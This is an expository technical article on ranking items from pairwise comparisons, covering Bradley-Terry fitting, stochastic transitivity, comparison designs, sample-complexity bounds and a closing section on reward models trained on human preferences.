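With balanced data, Rank Centrality and HodgeRank don't need the Bradley-Terry model to be true, though the middle column could suggest that they do. But their guarantee does not extend to every low-noise matrix. For example, if $M_{12} = 0.9$, $M_{13} = 0.75$ and $M_{23} = 0.6$, the averages are about 0.72, 0.40 and 0.38, so the matrix is low-noise. Counting wins and fitting a Bradley-Terry model both give the majority order 1, 2, 3, but average log-odds and Rank Centrality give 1, 3, 2. They place item 3 above item 2 because item 3 beats item 1 in 25% of comparisons and item 2 does so in only 10%. On the log-odds scale, this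 difference outweighs item 2's direct advantage over item 3. In Rank Centrality, the random walk spends 70% of its time at item 1, so results against that item dominate the scores.

Rank Centrality sometimes recovers the majority order when counting wins does not, because it gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. If A beats B with probability 0.61, A beats C with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.9, counting wins puts B first, whereas Rank Centrality gives the majority order A, B, C. Neither method is better in general when each of two items has the higher win probability against some opponents. Nguyen proved that spectral ranking, the family to which Rank Centrality belongs, agrees with counting in the limit if every item has the same smooth noise distribution, unbounded in both directions, but can disagree with it otherwise.

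The last method in the table, which Rajkumar and Agarwal proposed, can recover a majority order that counting misses. The generalized low-noise condition requires only that there be *some* set of weights $\alpha_k$ on the opponents such that

$$\text{if } M_{ij} > \tfrac12, \text{ then } \sum_k \alpha_k M_{ik} > \sum_k \alpha_k M_{jk}$$

The support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points, looks for such weights in the data. For the 0.51 matrix, we can put nearly all the weight on item 1 and a little on item 2. Against item 1 alone, the three items have win probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.49. The small weight on item 2 separates items 2 and 3, so the weighted averages follow the majority order.

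### Which order is right

SST is exactly the condition under which changing the mix of opponents never reverses which of two items does better on average. If row $i$ is at least as high as row $j$ in every column, item $i$ has at least as high an average against any mix of opponents. If the rows cross, item $i$ does better against one opponent and item $j$ does better against another, so a mix made up mostly of the first opponent ranks the two items in the opposite order from a mix made up mostly of the second.

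Without SST, a ranking by wins depends partly on which other items are in the set. In the 0.51 matrix, item 1 has a higher average than item 2 only if item 3 makes up less than 2% of the opponents. Whether that matters depends on why item 3 is there. If the items are chess players and the opponents are the actual field, the player who reliably beats weak opponents deserves the higher place. If the items are drafts of a letter and item 3 is a draft that nobody would send, there is little reason for it to affect the order of the other two. In that case the majority order is the better choice, and it is also the order that weak and moderate transitivity assume.

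Ranking by $\tau$ doesn't reward reliability in general, although it does put the erratic cook below a more reliable colleague, and many diners would agree with that. If we give the standard deviation of 5 to the item with mean 0 instead, and 0.1 to the other two, the averages become 0.69, 0.35 and 0.46. The worst and least reliable item now ranks above the second. Noise pulls an item's win probabilities toward 1/2, which lowers $\tau$ for a good item and raises it for a bad one. If the aim is to order the items by mean quality, and the noise is symmetric, the majority order is right in both cases and the order by $\tau$ is wrong in both.

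## When some pairs are compared more often than others

Few real comparison designs are balanced. Chess players mostly meet opponents near their own level, and judges rarely compare all 4,950 pairs of 100 recipes. An item's win rate then depends on its opponents as well as its quality. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model corrects for this if the data follow the model. If the data satisfy only SST, the fit can put two items in the wrong order, however much data there are.

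### Correcting for the opposition

Suppose items A, B, C and D have strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and follow the Bradley-Terry model. Judges compare A with B 90 times, B with C 30 times and C with D 90 times. The stronger item in each pair has 2:1 odds of being preferred, and we assume the results match these odds exactly to keep chance out of the example.

| | Results | Total wins | Win rate | True strength |
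|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60–30 against B | 60 of 90 | 67% | 8 |
| B | 30–60 against A, 20–10 against C | 50 of 120 | 42% | 4 |
| C | 10–20 against B, 60–30 against D | 70 of 120 | 58% | 2 |
| D | 30–60 against C | 30 of 90 | 33% | 1 |

C has the most wins and a higher win rate than B, although B is twice as strong as C and won their direct comparisons. This is because three quarters of B's comparisons were against the strongest item, while three quarters of C's were against the weakest.

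The maximum likelihood fit doesn't make this mistake, because it matches each item's wins to the number expected against the opponents it actually met. With the true strengths, B's expected wins are

$$90 \times \frac{4}{4+8} + 30 \times \frac{4}{4+2} = 30 + 20 = 50$$

which is B's actual total. The same is true of the other three items, so the true strengths solve the likelihood equations, and the solution is unique up to a common factor.

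This argument holds whichever pairs the judges compared, as long as the design is connected, meaning that a chain of compared pairs links any item to any other. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that with unlimited data on each compared pair, maximum likelihood then recovers every score exactly. It therefore recovers the win probabilities of pairs that nobody compared, such as A's odds of 8:1 against D. However, Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, note that on an incomplete design, win rates may give a different order from the Bradley-Terry scores even if the model is true.

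With limited data, the correction is only as reliable as the comparisons that link the items. Here, only the 30 comparisons of B with C link A and B to C and D. If B and C were evenly matched, B would still win 20 or more of the 30 about 5% of the time. Bong and Rinaldo bound the error of the fit for arbitrary designs, and their bounds depend on which pairs are compared and how lopsided the win probabilities are.

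### A reversed order

Now take four items, listed from best to worst, with the win probabilities

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.55 & 0.60 & 0.95 \\ 0.45 & 0.50 & 0.55 & 0.90 \\ 0.40 & 0.45 & 0.50 & 0.55 \\ 0.05 & 0.10 & 0.45 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows never cross, so the matrix satisfies SST with the order 1, 2, 3, 4. It doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry model, because item 3 is only slightly better than item 4 head to head but does far better against items 1 and 2 than item 4 does.

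Suppose the judges compare only the pairs 1–3, 3–4 and 4–2, as often as we like. These pairs form a chain without loops, so the Bradley-Terry model can match all three win probabilities exactly. Its odds for item 1 against item 2 are the product of the odds along the chain:

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times \frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.20$$

The fitted score difference is $\hat w_1 - \hat w_2 = \log 0.20 \approx -1.59$, so the model gives item 1 a 17% chance of beating item 2, when the true chance is 55%. Thurstone's link gives 18%.

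The error comes from the middle of the chain. Item 2 beats item 4 in 90% of comparisons, and item 4 wins nearly half of its comparisons with item 3, so the model gives item 2 an 88% chance of beating item 3. The true probability is 55%, which is lower than item 1's 60% chance of beating item 3.

No goodness-of-fit check could reveal the problem, because the model fits the compared pairs perfectly. Makur and Singh point out more generally that data cannot show whether the model holds for pairs that nobody compared.

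A method that assumes only SST couldn't identify the true order either. The fitted Bradley-Terry matrix also satisfies SST, with the order 2, 1, 3, 4, and it agrees with the true matrix on every compared pair. The Bradley-Terry model gives a definite answer only because it assumes more, and the extra assumption is false in this case.

Pananjady and colleagues prove that many common designs have this weakness. Their argument uses a simple kind of SST matrix, in which the better item wins with the same probability in every pair. If a group of items are next to each other in the order and nobody has compared any two of them, rearranging the group doesn't affect the data, because each item in it has the same win probability against any given outsider. If half of a large set of items have never been compared with each other, any estimate of $M$ can have a root mean square error of about 25 percentage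 points in the worst case, even with unlimited data on the pairs that were compared. Such a design can easily be connected, which would be enough to estimate $M$ under the Bradley-Terry model.

Pananjady and colleagues show that randomly assigning items to places in the design allows estimates to converge under SST on many of the same designs. An item's opponents are then a random sample of the other items, so its win rate estimates its average win probability, with an accuracy that depends on how many opponents it has. Random assignment helps even with the four items above, although a chain gives each of them only one or two opponents. In ten of the twelve ways to arrange them in a chain, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the right order of all four. Researchers can't use this method if they receive the data after the schedule was set.

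### The design as a set of weights

When the Bradley-Terry model is false, no set of scores can match every win probability, so the fitted probabilities will be wrong for some pairs. The size of each error depends on how often each pair is compared.

Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that are between $i$ and $j$, and let $\hat M_{ij} = \sigma(w_i - w_j)$. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood minimizes

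$$-\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\left[M_{ij}\log \hat M_{ij} + M_{ji}\log \hat M_{ji}\right]$$

We can add $\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\left[M_{ij}\log M_{ij} + M_{ji}\log M_{ji}\right]$ without changing which scores are best, because it doesn't depend on the scores. This gives

$$\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\, D(M_{ij} \,\|\, \hat M_{ij}), \qquad D(p\,\|\,r) = p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

The function $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coin flips with probabilities $p$ and $r$ of heads. It is zero if $p = r$ and positive otherwise. The fit is therefore the Bradley-Terry matrix closest to $M$, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* for a more general setting, where the scores may also depend on a context such as the question that two responses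 answer.

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the sum can reach zero, and every compared pair then has the right probability whatever the weights are. If the model is false, changing the weights generally changes the fitted scores. Pairs with zero weight have no influence on the fit, which is how the fit to the four items could be so wrong about items 1 and 2.

Adding direct comparisons of these two items helps less than one might expect:

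| Design | Fitted chance that item 1 beats item 2 |
|---|---|
| 1–3, 3–4 and 4–2 equally often | 17% |
| The same, plus 1–2 as often as each other pair | 46% |
| The same, plus 1–2 three times as often | 52% |
| All six pairs equally often | 56% |

The true probability is 55%. In the second design, a quarter of the comparisons are between items 1 and 2. Item 1 wins most of these, but the fit still ranks item 2 higher because the indirect evidence from the rest of the loop outweighs the direct result. Item 1 ranks higher only when the judges compare the two items about 1.9 times as often as each of the other three pairs.

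Pukdee and colleagues also tested the theorem on synthetic data. They took win probabilities that followed the Bradley-Terry model and altered them so that the model no longer held but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. They then trained a small neural network on samples from each version. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the win probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry held, but was still 6.6 points when it did not.

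### Items with the same opponents

Under SST, we can preserve the order of two items by comparing one as often as the other with each remaining item. The rest of the design can be as uneven as we like, provided the design as a whole is connected.

To prove this, we set the derivative of the weighted divergence with respect to $w_i$ to zero:

$$\sum_{k \ne i} q_{ik} M_{ik} = \sum_{k \ne i} q_{ik} \hat M_{ik}$$

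Suppose that $i$ ranks above $j$ and that $q_{ik} = q_{jk}$ for every other item $k$. Subtracting the equation for $j$ from the equation for $i$ gives

$$\sum_{k \ne i,j} q_{ik}(M_{ik} - M_{jk}) + q_{ij}(2M_{ij} - 1) = \sum_{k \ne i,j} q_{ik}(\hat M_{ik} - \hat M_{jk}) + q_{ij}(2\hat M_{ij} - 1)$$

By SST, no term on the left is negative. If $\hat w_i$ were less than $\hat w_j$, every positively weighted term on the right would be negative, which is a contradiction. So $\hat w_i \ge \hat w_j$. The inequality is strict if $i$ does better than $j$ against at least one opponent they both met, or if they met each other and $M_{ij} > 1/2$.

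The chain fails this condition because item 1 was compared only with item 3, and item 2 only with item 4. A balanced design satisfies it for every pair of items.

The condition is useful because it concerns only the two items of interest. To choose between two new recipes, judges could compare each of them equally often with the same five established recipes. It doesn't matter how often the established recipes are compared with each other, or whether the new ones are compared directly. For a finite set of results, the same subtraction shows that the two recipes' fitted scores are in the same order as their numbers of wins, if finite scores exist.

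The conclusion also holds when the two items have different numbers of comparisons, as long as they face the other opponents in the same proportions. For example, if the first item meets each of those opponents twice as often as the second does, we can halve the first item's equation before subtracting.

### Elo under different matchmaking

A rating system's matchmaking determines its comparison design. The guarantee that Tang and colleagues prove for Elo under SST covers uniform matchmaking and any scheme in which the chance that $i$ meets $j$ has the form $q_iq_j$. Under such a scheme, some players can play far more often than others, but everyone draws opponents from the same mix. Dividing player $i$'s equation by $q_i$ gives

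$$\sum_j q_j M_{ij} = \sum_j q_j\,\sigma(\hat w_i - \hat w_j)$$

The sums can include $j = i$, since that term is the same on both sides. The right side is the same increasing function of $\hat w_i$ for every player, so the ratings put the players in the same order as their average win probabilities against the common mix. These averages may differ from $\tau$, but under SST they give the same order.

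The guarantee does not hold for every choice of which pairs play. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players whose win probabilities satisfy SST, with player 1 the strongest and player 5 the weakest. Only neighbors in the chain 1–2–4–5–3 play each other. With unlimited data, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores for players 1 to 5 are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0, so player 3 ranks above player 2. The model gives player 2 about a 2% chance of beating player 3, but the true probability is 60%.

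The cause is the same as with the four items. Player 3 meets only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. Player 4 beats player 5 just 51% of the time, so the model gives those two almost equal scores and gives player 3 a far higher score than player 4. Player 2 wins 70% of the time against player 4, and so gets a much lower score than player 3.

The usual uncertainty intervals describe how much the scores would vary with new games under the same schedule. They do not measure how the scores would change under a different schedule. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and estimated each score's uncertainty by refitting the model to 100 random resamples of the games. The resulting interval was 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3.

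Real matchmaking is usually far from uniform. In seven of the eight datasets that Tang and colleagues examined, stronger players tended to meet stronger opponents. The correlation between opponents' estimated scores was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.40 in online chess and 0.37 in chatbot comparisons. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, where the correlation was −0.07.

Matching players with others near their own level is probably less dangerous than the five-player chain. Two players with similar ratings then face similar opponents, so the equal-opponents condition roughly holds for them. It fails for players at very different levels, but their true strengths also tend to differ more, so it takes a larger error to reverse their order. The risk is greater when two groups of items have separate sets of opponents and few comparisons link them, as with players in two countries who rarely travel.

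### Uneven weights in a balanced design

Rank Centrality weights opponents unevenly even when every pair meets equally often, because it gives more credit for beating items where its random walk spends more time. Makur and Singh ask how far the win probabilities must be from the Bradley-Terry model before this changes the ranking. They compare the order by average win probability with what they call the "BTL ranking", the order of the random walk's long-run shares of time. Their result therefore applies to Rank Centrality but not to maximum likelihood, which always ranks by wins on a balanced design.

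In one sequence of matrices, the two rankings disagree about a pair of items even though the root mean square distance to the nearest Bradley-Terry matrix shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the example with 1,000 items, nearly all comparisons are coin flips, but item 1 wins only 42% of the time against each of 500 opponents. Item 2 loses almost every comparison with 80 of those 500 opponents and is even with everyone else.

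If every pair of items were compared once, item 2 would win 0.01 more comparisons than item 1 on average, so it ranks higher by average win probability. But Rank Centrality puts item 1 first. Because 80 opponents almost always beat item 2, the random walk spends slightly more time on them, and item 1 still wins 42% of its comparisons with them.

The probabilities in this matrix differ from 50% by a root mean square of only 0.7 percentage points. Makur and Singh show that, for a fixed number of comparisons per pair, the smallest departure from the model that any test can reliably detect also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The two rankings can therefore disagree when the departure is close to the smallest that a test could detect.

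Three features of the example make the result less alarming than it sounds. The distance is small because it averages over a million entries, nearly all of which are exactly 1/2, but some of item 2's win probabilities are off by almost 50 percentage points. The two items' average win probabilities differ by only 0.00001, so establishing which is higher would take an enormous amount of data. Item 1 does better against the 80 opponents and item 2 does better against the other 420, so their rows cross and the matrix falls outside SST, under which the two methods agree.

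## How much data the order and the probabilities require

A dataset can be large enough to rank items but too small to estimate their win probabilities, or the reverse. If 100 items are nearly identical, it takes little data to establish that every win probability is close to 1/2 but a lot to find the order. If the better item always wins, one comparison per pair reveals the whole order. The data needed for the order generally depend on how far apart the items' average win probabilities are, and the data needed for the probabilities depend on what one assumes about $M$.

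### The gap that counting wins can detect

Suppose that every pair of items meets $r$ times and that $\tau_i$ exceeds $\tau_j$ by $\Delta$. On average, item $i$ then wins $nr\Delta$ more comparisons than item $j$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent results strays from its mean, limits the chance that luck cancels this lead:

$$P(W_i \le W_j) \le e^{-nr\Delta^2}$$

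The bound holds for any $M$, including one that violates every form of transitivity. To find the exact set of the top $k$ items, counting wins must correctly order each of the $k(n-k)$ pairs made up of one item inside the set and one outside. There are at most $n^2/4$ such pairs, so if $\Delta$ is the gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th averages, the chance of any mistake is at most

$$\frac{n^2}{4}\,e^{-nr\Delta^2}$$

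This is small once $\Delta$ is a few times $\sqrt{\log n/(nr)}$.

Shah and Wainwright prove a version for incomplete data. Each pair has $r$ chances to be compared, and each chance leads to a comparison with probability $p$, so an item takes part in roughly $npr$ comparisons. If

$$\tau_{(k)} - \tau_{(k+1)} \ge 8\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npr}}$$

where $\tau_{(k)}$ is the $k$th largest average, counting wins returns exactly the top $k$ items, with an error probability of at most $n^{-14}$. They also prove a limit in the other direction. If the gap may be as small as 1/7 of the same square root, then for every method there is some $M$ on which it fails at least one time in seven. This second result requires $p \ge \log n/(2nr)$, because with fewer comparisons one can expect at least $\sqrt{n}$ items never to be compared at all.

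For $n = 100$, $p = 1$ and $r = 100$, the square root is about 0.021. Counting wins is therefore guaranteed to succeed if the gap is at least 0.17, and no method can be reliable for every matrix with a gap of 0.003. These limits are far apart even with 495,000 comparisons, partly because the guarantee is for an error probability of $100^{-14}$, or $10^{-28}$, which is much smaller than anyone needs. By the simpler bound for complete data, a gap of 0.036 keeps the chance of a mistake below 1%.

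The full order is much harder to recover than the top $k$, because every gap between neighbors must be large enough. The averages all lie between 0 and 1, so the smallest gap among $n$ items cannot exceed $1/n$. With 100 items, the condition with the constant 8 can hold for every gap only if each pair is compared at least 29,500 times.

Allowing a few mistakes reduces the cost enormously. Shah and Wainwright show that if up to $h$ of the $k$ chosen items may be wrong, the relevant gap is the one between the items ranked $k-h$ and $k+h+1$. Suppose 100 items have averages spaced 0.005 apart. By the Hoeffding bound, these numbers of comparisons are enough for a 99% chance of success:

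| Goal | Comparisons per pair |
|---|---|
| Full order | 3,700 |
| Exact top 25 | 1,850 |
| Top 25 with at most four wrong | 26 |

Someone choosing 25 items for a second round of testing would rarely have a reason to pay for the exact set.

### What the Bradley-Terry assumption saves

Shah and Wainwright's lower limit holds even if the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that one item beats each of 99 others with probability 0.503, and that the others are evenly matched. This is a Bradley-Terry matrix with a gap of 0.003. If every pair is compared 100 times, each item takes part in 9,900 comparisons, and the best item wins on average about 30 more than half of them. The standard deviation of its total is about 50, and the highest total among the other 99 items will probably be about 125 above half. In a balanced design, the win totals contain all the information the Bradley-Terry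 model uses, so a more elaborate fit would not help.

For the best item to come first 99% of the time, the gap must be about 0.026. The bound that assumes nothing about $M$ requires a gap that is not much larger, 0.036. So in the worst case, knowing that the data follow the Bradley-Terry model reduces the amount of data needed only by a constant factor.

Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm that Chen and Suh designed for Bradley-Terry data. In simulations with 500 items, both algorithms found the exact top 125 when the data followed the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model. Counting also succeeded every time on three other kinds of data, while Spectral MLE often failed:

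- Bradley-Terry data with one added item that always beat the top quarter and always lost to everything else
- SST matrices without a link function
- a mixture of two groups of people with opposite preferences

These failures are not evidence against maximum likelihood itself. Every pair was compared equally often, so an exact Bradley-Terry fit would have ranked the items by number of wins, as counting did.

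No method does much better than counting wins on the hardest matrices with a given gap, but counting is optimal only in this sense. On other matrices it can need far more comparisons than another method. If the better of two items wins 60% of the time in every pair, the average win probabilities of neighbors among 100 items differ by only 0.002. To get the full order right 99% of the time, counting wins needs roughly 17,000 comparisons per pair, while taking the majority result for each pair separately needs about 500. Only the direct comparisons between two neighbors distinguish them here, and counting combines these with results against the 98 other items, which add only noise.

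### Why SST is enough to estimate the probabilities

For the second task, the usual measure of error is the squared difference between the estimated and true win probabilities, averaged over all entries of $M$. If each pair meets only once, a single win or loss is too little data to estimate that pair's entry on its own, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on how much the assumptions allow one to learn from other pairs.

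The Bradley-Terry model has $n$ scores to estimate from about $n^2/2$ comparisons. Each score draws on about $n$ results, so the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Shah and colleagues prove this rate for maximum likelihood with the logistic link and others like it. They also prove that the best possible error under SST, which allows every entry of the matrix to be different, lies between $c/n$ and $C\log^2(n)/n$ for some constants $c$ and $C$. Dropping the link function therefore increases the error by at most a factor of order $\log^2(n)$.

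A rough count explains why. When the items are listed from best to worst, the entries of $M$ never fall from left to right and never rise from top to bottom. The border of the region where the entries are at least 0.7 is therefore a staircase with at most $2n$ steps, each either across or down. Four such staircases, at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, determine every win probability to within 0.1. For 1,000 items, specifying the staircases takes at most 8,000 yes-or-no choices, and specifying the order takes about 8,500 more. There are 499,500 comparisons from which to learn these choices.

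The average error cannot shrink faster than $1/n$, because SST leaves some probabilities free to vary. Suppose each item always beats everything ranked two or more places below it. Its chance of beating the item directly below can then be anything from 1/2 to 1, and the only evidence about that chance is the one comparison between the two items. About $n$ of the $n^2/2$ pairs are adjacent in the ranking, so the average error is at least of order $1/n$.

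Moderate stochastic transitivity leaves far too many entries free. Number the items from best to worst, and let every pair be evenly matched except those in which an odd-numbered item meets a lower-ranked even-numbered item. Each of the remaining probabilities can take any value from 1/2 to 1. For an odd $i$, an even $k$ below it and any item $j$ between them, moderate transitivity requires only that $M_{ik}$ be at least the smaller of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{jk}$. The smaller value is always 1/2, because $M_{ij} = 1/2$ if $j$ is odd and $M_{jk} = 1/2$ if $j$ is even.

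About a quarter of all pairs are free, however many items there are. If each free probability is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, the best estimate from one comparison has a root mean square error of about 20 percentage points. Shah and colleagues conclude that no method can estimate $M$ consistently under moderate transitivity, and the same is true of weak transitivity, which allows even more matrices. Comparing each pair many times would solve the problem, but only by estimating each probability separately, without using transitivity.

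### Searching through the orders

Least squares achieves the $1/n$ rate under SST by finding the SST matrix closest to the table of wins and losses. For a known order this is manageable, because the SST matrices with that order form a convex set. But the order is unknown, and there are $n!$ possible orders, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for 20 items. Shah and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can compute the closest matrix in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

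Singular value thresholding avoids the search. It writes the table of results as a sum of $n$ simple patterns. Each entry in a pattern is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, and the pattern's singular value measures its strength. A few strong patterns can approximate an SST matrix well, while noise is spread thinly over many, so the method shrinks all the singular values and drops the weakest patterns.

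Keeping $s$ patterns adds noise of order $s/n$ to the mean squared error, while dropping the rest adds an approximation error of order $1/s$. The best balance is $s = \sqrt{n}$, which gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Shah and colleagues proved that the method achieves this rate over the whole SST class and that no choice of threshold improves the rate.

This slow rate matters when deciding whether to give up a simple model. In the four-car example, the best link function is off by about 3 percentage points. With one comparison per pair, and ignoring constants and logarithms, singular value thresholding would need about a million items to be that accurate, and least squares about a thousand. With fewer items, a somewhat wrong parametric model may well give better probabilities than a method that is right in the limit.

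Ranking the items by wins and then fitting an SST matrix with that order also gives $1/\sqrt{n}$. With one comparison per pair, luck can reverse two items whose averages differ by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Under SST, the differences between their rows all have the same sign and are at most 1 in size, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k (M_{ik} - M_{jk})^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_k |M_{ik} - M_{jk}| = |\tau_i - \tau_j|$$

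The error from swapping the two items is therefore at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. It can be that large when the whole difference comes from a few opponents. Suppose that two of 10,000 items do equally well except against 200 weak opponents, which the first always beats and the second beats half the time. The first can expect 100 extra wins, which is only about 1.4 standard deviations, though someone who knew to look at those 200 opponents would have no doubt about which item was better.

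Faster methods try to find such opponents. Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2018), in *Breaking the $1/\sqrt{n}$ Barrier*, used a preliminary ranking to group opponents into blocks, then compared items block by block. This reduced the error to $n^{-3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Moitra (2020) reduced it to nearly $n^{-5/6}$ by combining information from many items at once. They pointed out that methods that compare the records of only two items at a time cannot reach this rate.

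Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2023), in *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time*, reached a rate of $n^{-5/6}$ up to logarithmic factors and extended the result to incomplete data. Their algorithm takes a group of items whose order is still unclear, along with items already ranked confidently above and below the group. The records of these outer items bracket the group's win probabilities against each opponent. If the bracket is narrow for an opponent, all the items in the group do about equally well against it, so the algorithm drops that opponent. It then weights the remaining opponents using a spectral method related to singular value thresholding.

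The last column of the table shows how many times more items each method needs to cut its mean squared error to a tenth, still with one comparison per pair:

| Method | Error under SST, up to logarithms | Growth in $n$ for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value thresholding | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
| Mao and colleagues | $n^{-3/4}$ | 22 times |
| Pilliat and colleagues | $n^{-5/6}$ | 16 times |
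| Least squares over all orders | $n^{-1}$ | 10 times |

Only the last method has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Its rate is better than the best known polynomial-time rate by a factor of $n^{1/6}$, which is about 3 for 1,000 items. *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025), a survey written for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, still gives $n^{-5/6}$ as the best polynomial-time rate for SST. It lists the existence of an efficient optimal algorithm as an open problem for a closely related model, in which the rows and columns have separate unknown orders.

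It is hard to guess whether the gap will close. Researchers had conjectured a similar gap for a more general model, in which only the rows have an order, but Pilliat and colleagues proved that it does not exist. In that model, $n^{-5/6}$ is the best possible error in recovering the order. To beat this rate for SST, a method would therefore have to use the order of the columns as well. *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* (2018), a fuller version of Mao and colleagues' paper, describes a related obstacle. If a standard conjecture about the difficulty of finding hidden groups in random networks is true, no polynomial-time method can fully exploit every kind of simple structure that an SST matrix might have. But this would not rule out a $1/n$ rate in the worst case.

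### An order from majorities alone

Weak transitivity can be enough for finding the order, though not for estimating the probabilities. The maximum score estimator, which statisticians proposed for this purpose in 2025, chooses the order that agrees with the most comparisons. For pairwise data, this is the same criterion as the Kemeny ranking.

To see why it works, suppose each pair meets once and the higher-ranked item wins with probability at least $1/2 + \gamma$. Take any order that differs from the true one on $d$ pairs. Only the results for those $d$ pairs affect which of the two orders agrees with more comparisons, and each result favors the true order with probability at least $1/2 + \gamma$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the wrong order does at least as well as the true one with probability at most $e^{-2\gamma^2 d}$. There are $n!$ orders, so with high probability none of them does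 as well as the true order if it has more than about

$$d = \frac{\log(n!)}{2\gamma^2}$$

pairs wrong. This number grows like $n\log n$, while the number of pairs grows like $n^2$, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs shrinks to zero. If the better item always wins at least 75% of the time, the bound is 9.5% of pairs for 1,000 items and 1.3% for 10,000. The argument never compares one win probability with another, so it doesn't matter whether the rows cross.

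The guarantee depends heavily on $\gamma$. If the better item may win only 51% of the time, the bound is useless for fewer than about 100,000 items, unless each pair is compared many times.

Finding the best-scoring order is also computationally intractable in general. The proof applies to any order that agrees with at least as many comparisons as the true one, so the search need not find the very best. But nobody can check whether an order meets this condition without knowing the true order. Shah and colleagues cite an algorithm by Braverman and Mossel that finds the best order in polynomial time with high probability, provided that $\gamma$ is fixed. Its running time grows like $e^{\gamma^{-4}}$, which is $e^{10{,}000}$ for $\gamma = 0.1$, and Shah and colleagues left it out of their simulations as impractical.

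The estimator also wastes information when SST holds. It orders neighbors only by their direct comparisons, as in the earlier example with three groups of items. With one comparison per pair, their order depends on a single result, whereas counting wins also uses their results against every other item.

Ignoring indirect evidence can be an advantage on uneven designs. In the earlier chain of four items, the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly put item 2 above item 1. The majorities in that chain favor item 1 over item 3, item 3 over item 4, and item 2 over item 4. These majorities are consistent with either order of items 1 and 2, so the maximum score estimator leaves their order undecided.

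## Reward models trained on human comparisons

A reward model scores responses to a prompt, including responses that nobody has compared. Developers fit it to human comparisons by Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood, then use its scores to choose among new responses or to train another language model. Unlike players in a tournament, most responses appear in only one comparison.

### A score function instead of a list of scores

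The classic model gives each item its own number $w_i$. A reward model replaces these numbers with a function $r(x, y)$ of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, and the same parameters produce the score of every response. The probability that $y$ beats $y'$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)$$

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the function is usually a language model with one small addition. The network reads the prompt and the response, and a linear layer converts its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. If an annotator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss for that comparison is

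$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Summed over the data, this loss is the negative of the log-likelihood used for items. It is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training.

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt to $r$ does not change the model's predictions. The scores therefore have an arbitrary constant for each prompt, instead of the single constant in the model for items. If a poem scores 3 and a proof written for a different prompt scores 1, that is not evidence that the poem is better. For the same reason, it is hard to set a score above which a response is good enough to accept, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026)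 points out.

This loss is still the most common objective for reward models (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes many variants, none of which has become standard. For example, the developers of Llama 2 required a larger gap in score when annotators had expressed a stronger preference, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit had diminished. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used a scaled version of the loss and trained "generative" reward models, which write a critique before giving a score.

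Reward models can be trained on ratings instead of comparisons. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two approaches on a dataset whose responses had both kinds of annotation. Models trained to predict ratings did much better, although earlier work had found little difference for models with about 70 billion parameters.

### What replaces repeated matches

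In a typical dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons. Half the responses won their only comparison, the rest lost, and no chain of comparisons links one pair to another. If every response had its own free score, maximum likelihood would have no finite solution, and even infinite data of this kind would not determine the score of a new response.

Some datasets have more comparisons per response. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot from OpenAI, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, giving up to 36 pairs. The design is balanced within each prompt, but the pairs are not independent, and the top response in each ranking is still unbeaten. The developers processed all pairs from a prompt together because the reward model overfit when the pairs were shuffled into the dataset.

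A reward model can compare responses that annotators never compared, because it scores them by features they share with other responses. Suppose a response's score is the sum of one weight if it is correct and another if it is polite. Over many prompts, correct responses beat equally polite incorrect ones 80% of the time, and polite responses beat equally correct blunt ones 60% of the time. The weights are then $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The model gives a correct but blunt response a 73% chance of beating an incorrect but polite one, even if no annotator saw such a pair.

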